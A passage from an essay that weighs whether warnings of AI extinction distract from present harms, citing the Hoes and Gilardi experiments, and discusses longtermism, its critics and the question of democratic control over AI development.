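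In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across groups. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious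 it would be.

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and the third experiment. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, readers of the extinction headlines thought AI somewhat more capable of causing such harms. The only result that supports the deflection charge comes from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

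This is good evidence against the idea that one kind of fear automatically displaces the other. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to vindicate people who warn of extinction, since she announced the result by saying that the public puts current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes that phrase but welcomes the finding, which fits its argument that people who worry about one AI danger tend to worry about the others too.

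The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute, because their participants read a few headlines once and the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants can also rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide among them. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction through AI was discussed in the White House and at 10 Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. If such discussions divert policymakers' attention from present problems, a survey of the public will not detect it. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded, with suitable care, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

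Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning, communications and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They are giving advice to campaigners, but if they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues.

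### Where Assheuer's objection fits

Assheuer accuses the technology elite of placing humanity's technological destiny above democratic decisions, not of caring too much about the future. Some longtermist writing is open to that objection. Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* with suns that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms", treating an uninhabited universe as wasted. He has also suggested that a transformation of human biology may be needed to avoid an existential catastrophe. Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" might squander our legacy. Crary quotes the last two passages in her notes, and neither deals with what should happen if most people would like humanity to stay as it is.

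The New Statesman (2022) comes closest to Assheuer when it accuses MacAskill of techno-determinism, the belief that technology follows a course nobody can change. It says he takes for granted the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning computers that match or exceed human intellectual abilities. It also objects to his remark that AI agents might continue civilisation for billions of years after the last human had died. The remark is chilling, but the charge of determinism doesn't fit longtermism very well. In Jünger's account, people could do little but submit to a superior power, whereas longtermists try to influence the future because they believe it could go badly wrong and that our choices may decide it.

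They also disagree with Andreessen about what to do. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says that MacAskill's good future requires faster growth and technological progress, even at great sacrifice, and he does share Thiel's fear of stagnation. Bostrom starts from the premise that every second of delay in colonising the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, which seems to favour acceleration. But galaxies last for billions of years, and we can hardly delay colonisation by more than a few decades. He therefore concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, whereas Andreessen rejects any delay.

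Crary's complaint about philanthropy is closer to Assheuer's concern for democracy. She objects that tax exemptions let rich donors decide what counts as the public good with money that voters might otherwise have controlled. The objection is serious, but she makes it against large private foundations in general, and it would apply equally to one that funded opera houses. Assheuer's argument applies even less to effective altruists who buy mosquito nets, because buying nets doesn't serve a technological destiny or require anyone to submit to one.

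Assheuer's argument fits AI warnings worst of all, because Andreessen and Thiel attack the people who issue them. The division used to be less clear. Thiel gave the keynote at the Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, and a year later he complained that people were spending "way too little" time thinking about AI. Torres still cited him in 2021 as an example of billionaires' sympathy for longtermism, but by 2025 Thiel had turned against Bostrom. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, and in 2022 he recommended MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy". Assheuer groups Musk with Andreessen and doesn't mention this support.

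Musk's case also shows that people can warn about AI while building it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Hoes and Gilardi report that some critics think talk of extinction benefits technology companies, because it makes their products seem immensely powerful and directs attention to harms for which nobody can sue them yet. Andreessen, who has himself invested in the industry, evidently sees no such advantage.

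The German journalist Diez (2026), in *KI und Ideologiekritik*, takes the companies' warnings at their word. He is appalled that a few people say they are risking everyone else's survival and that the economic system rewards them with vast sums of money for it. He remarks that nobody would let them experiment with anthrax or an atomic bomb in this way. He concedes that AI is neither, but asks under what democratic conditions anyone should be allowed to build it.

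Diez's complaint is much closer to Assheuer's than the deflection charge is, and one can accept it without dismissing the warnings. If the danger is real, the case for letting the public decide becomes stronger. Assheuer's standard would count against a company that says AI might kill everyone and concludes that it should be the first to build it, because that leaves the decision with the company, but not against someone who gives the same warning and asks a parliament to stop the work. The standard is harder to apply to the global governance that Bostrom has called for, which could take the decision away from companies without giving voters any more control over it.
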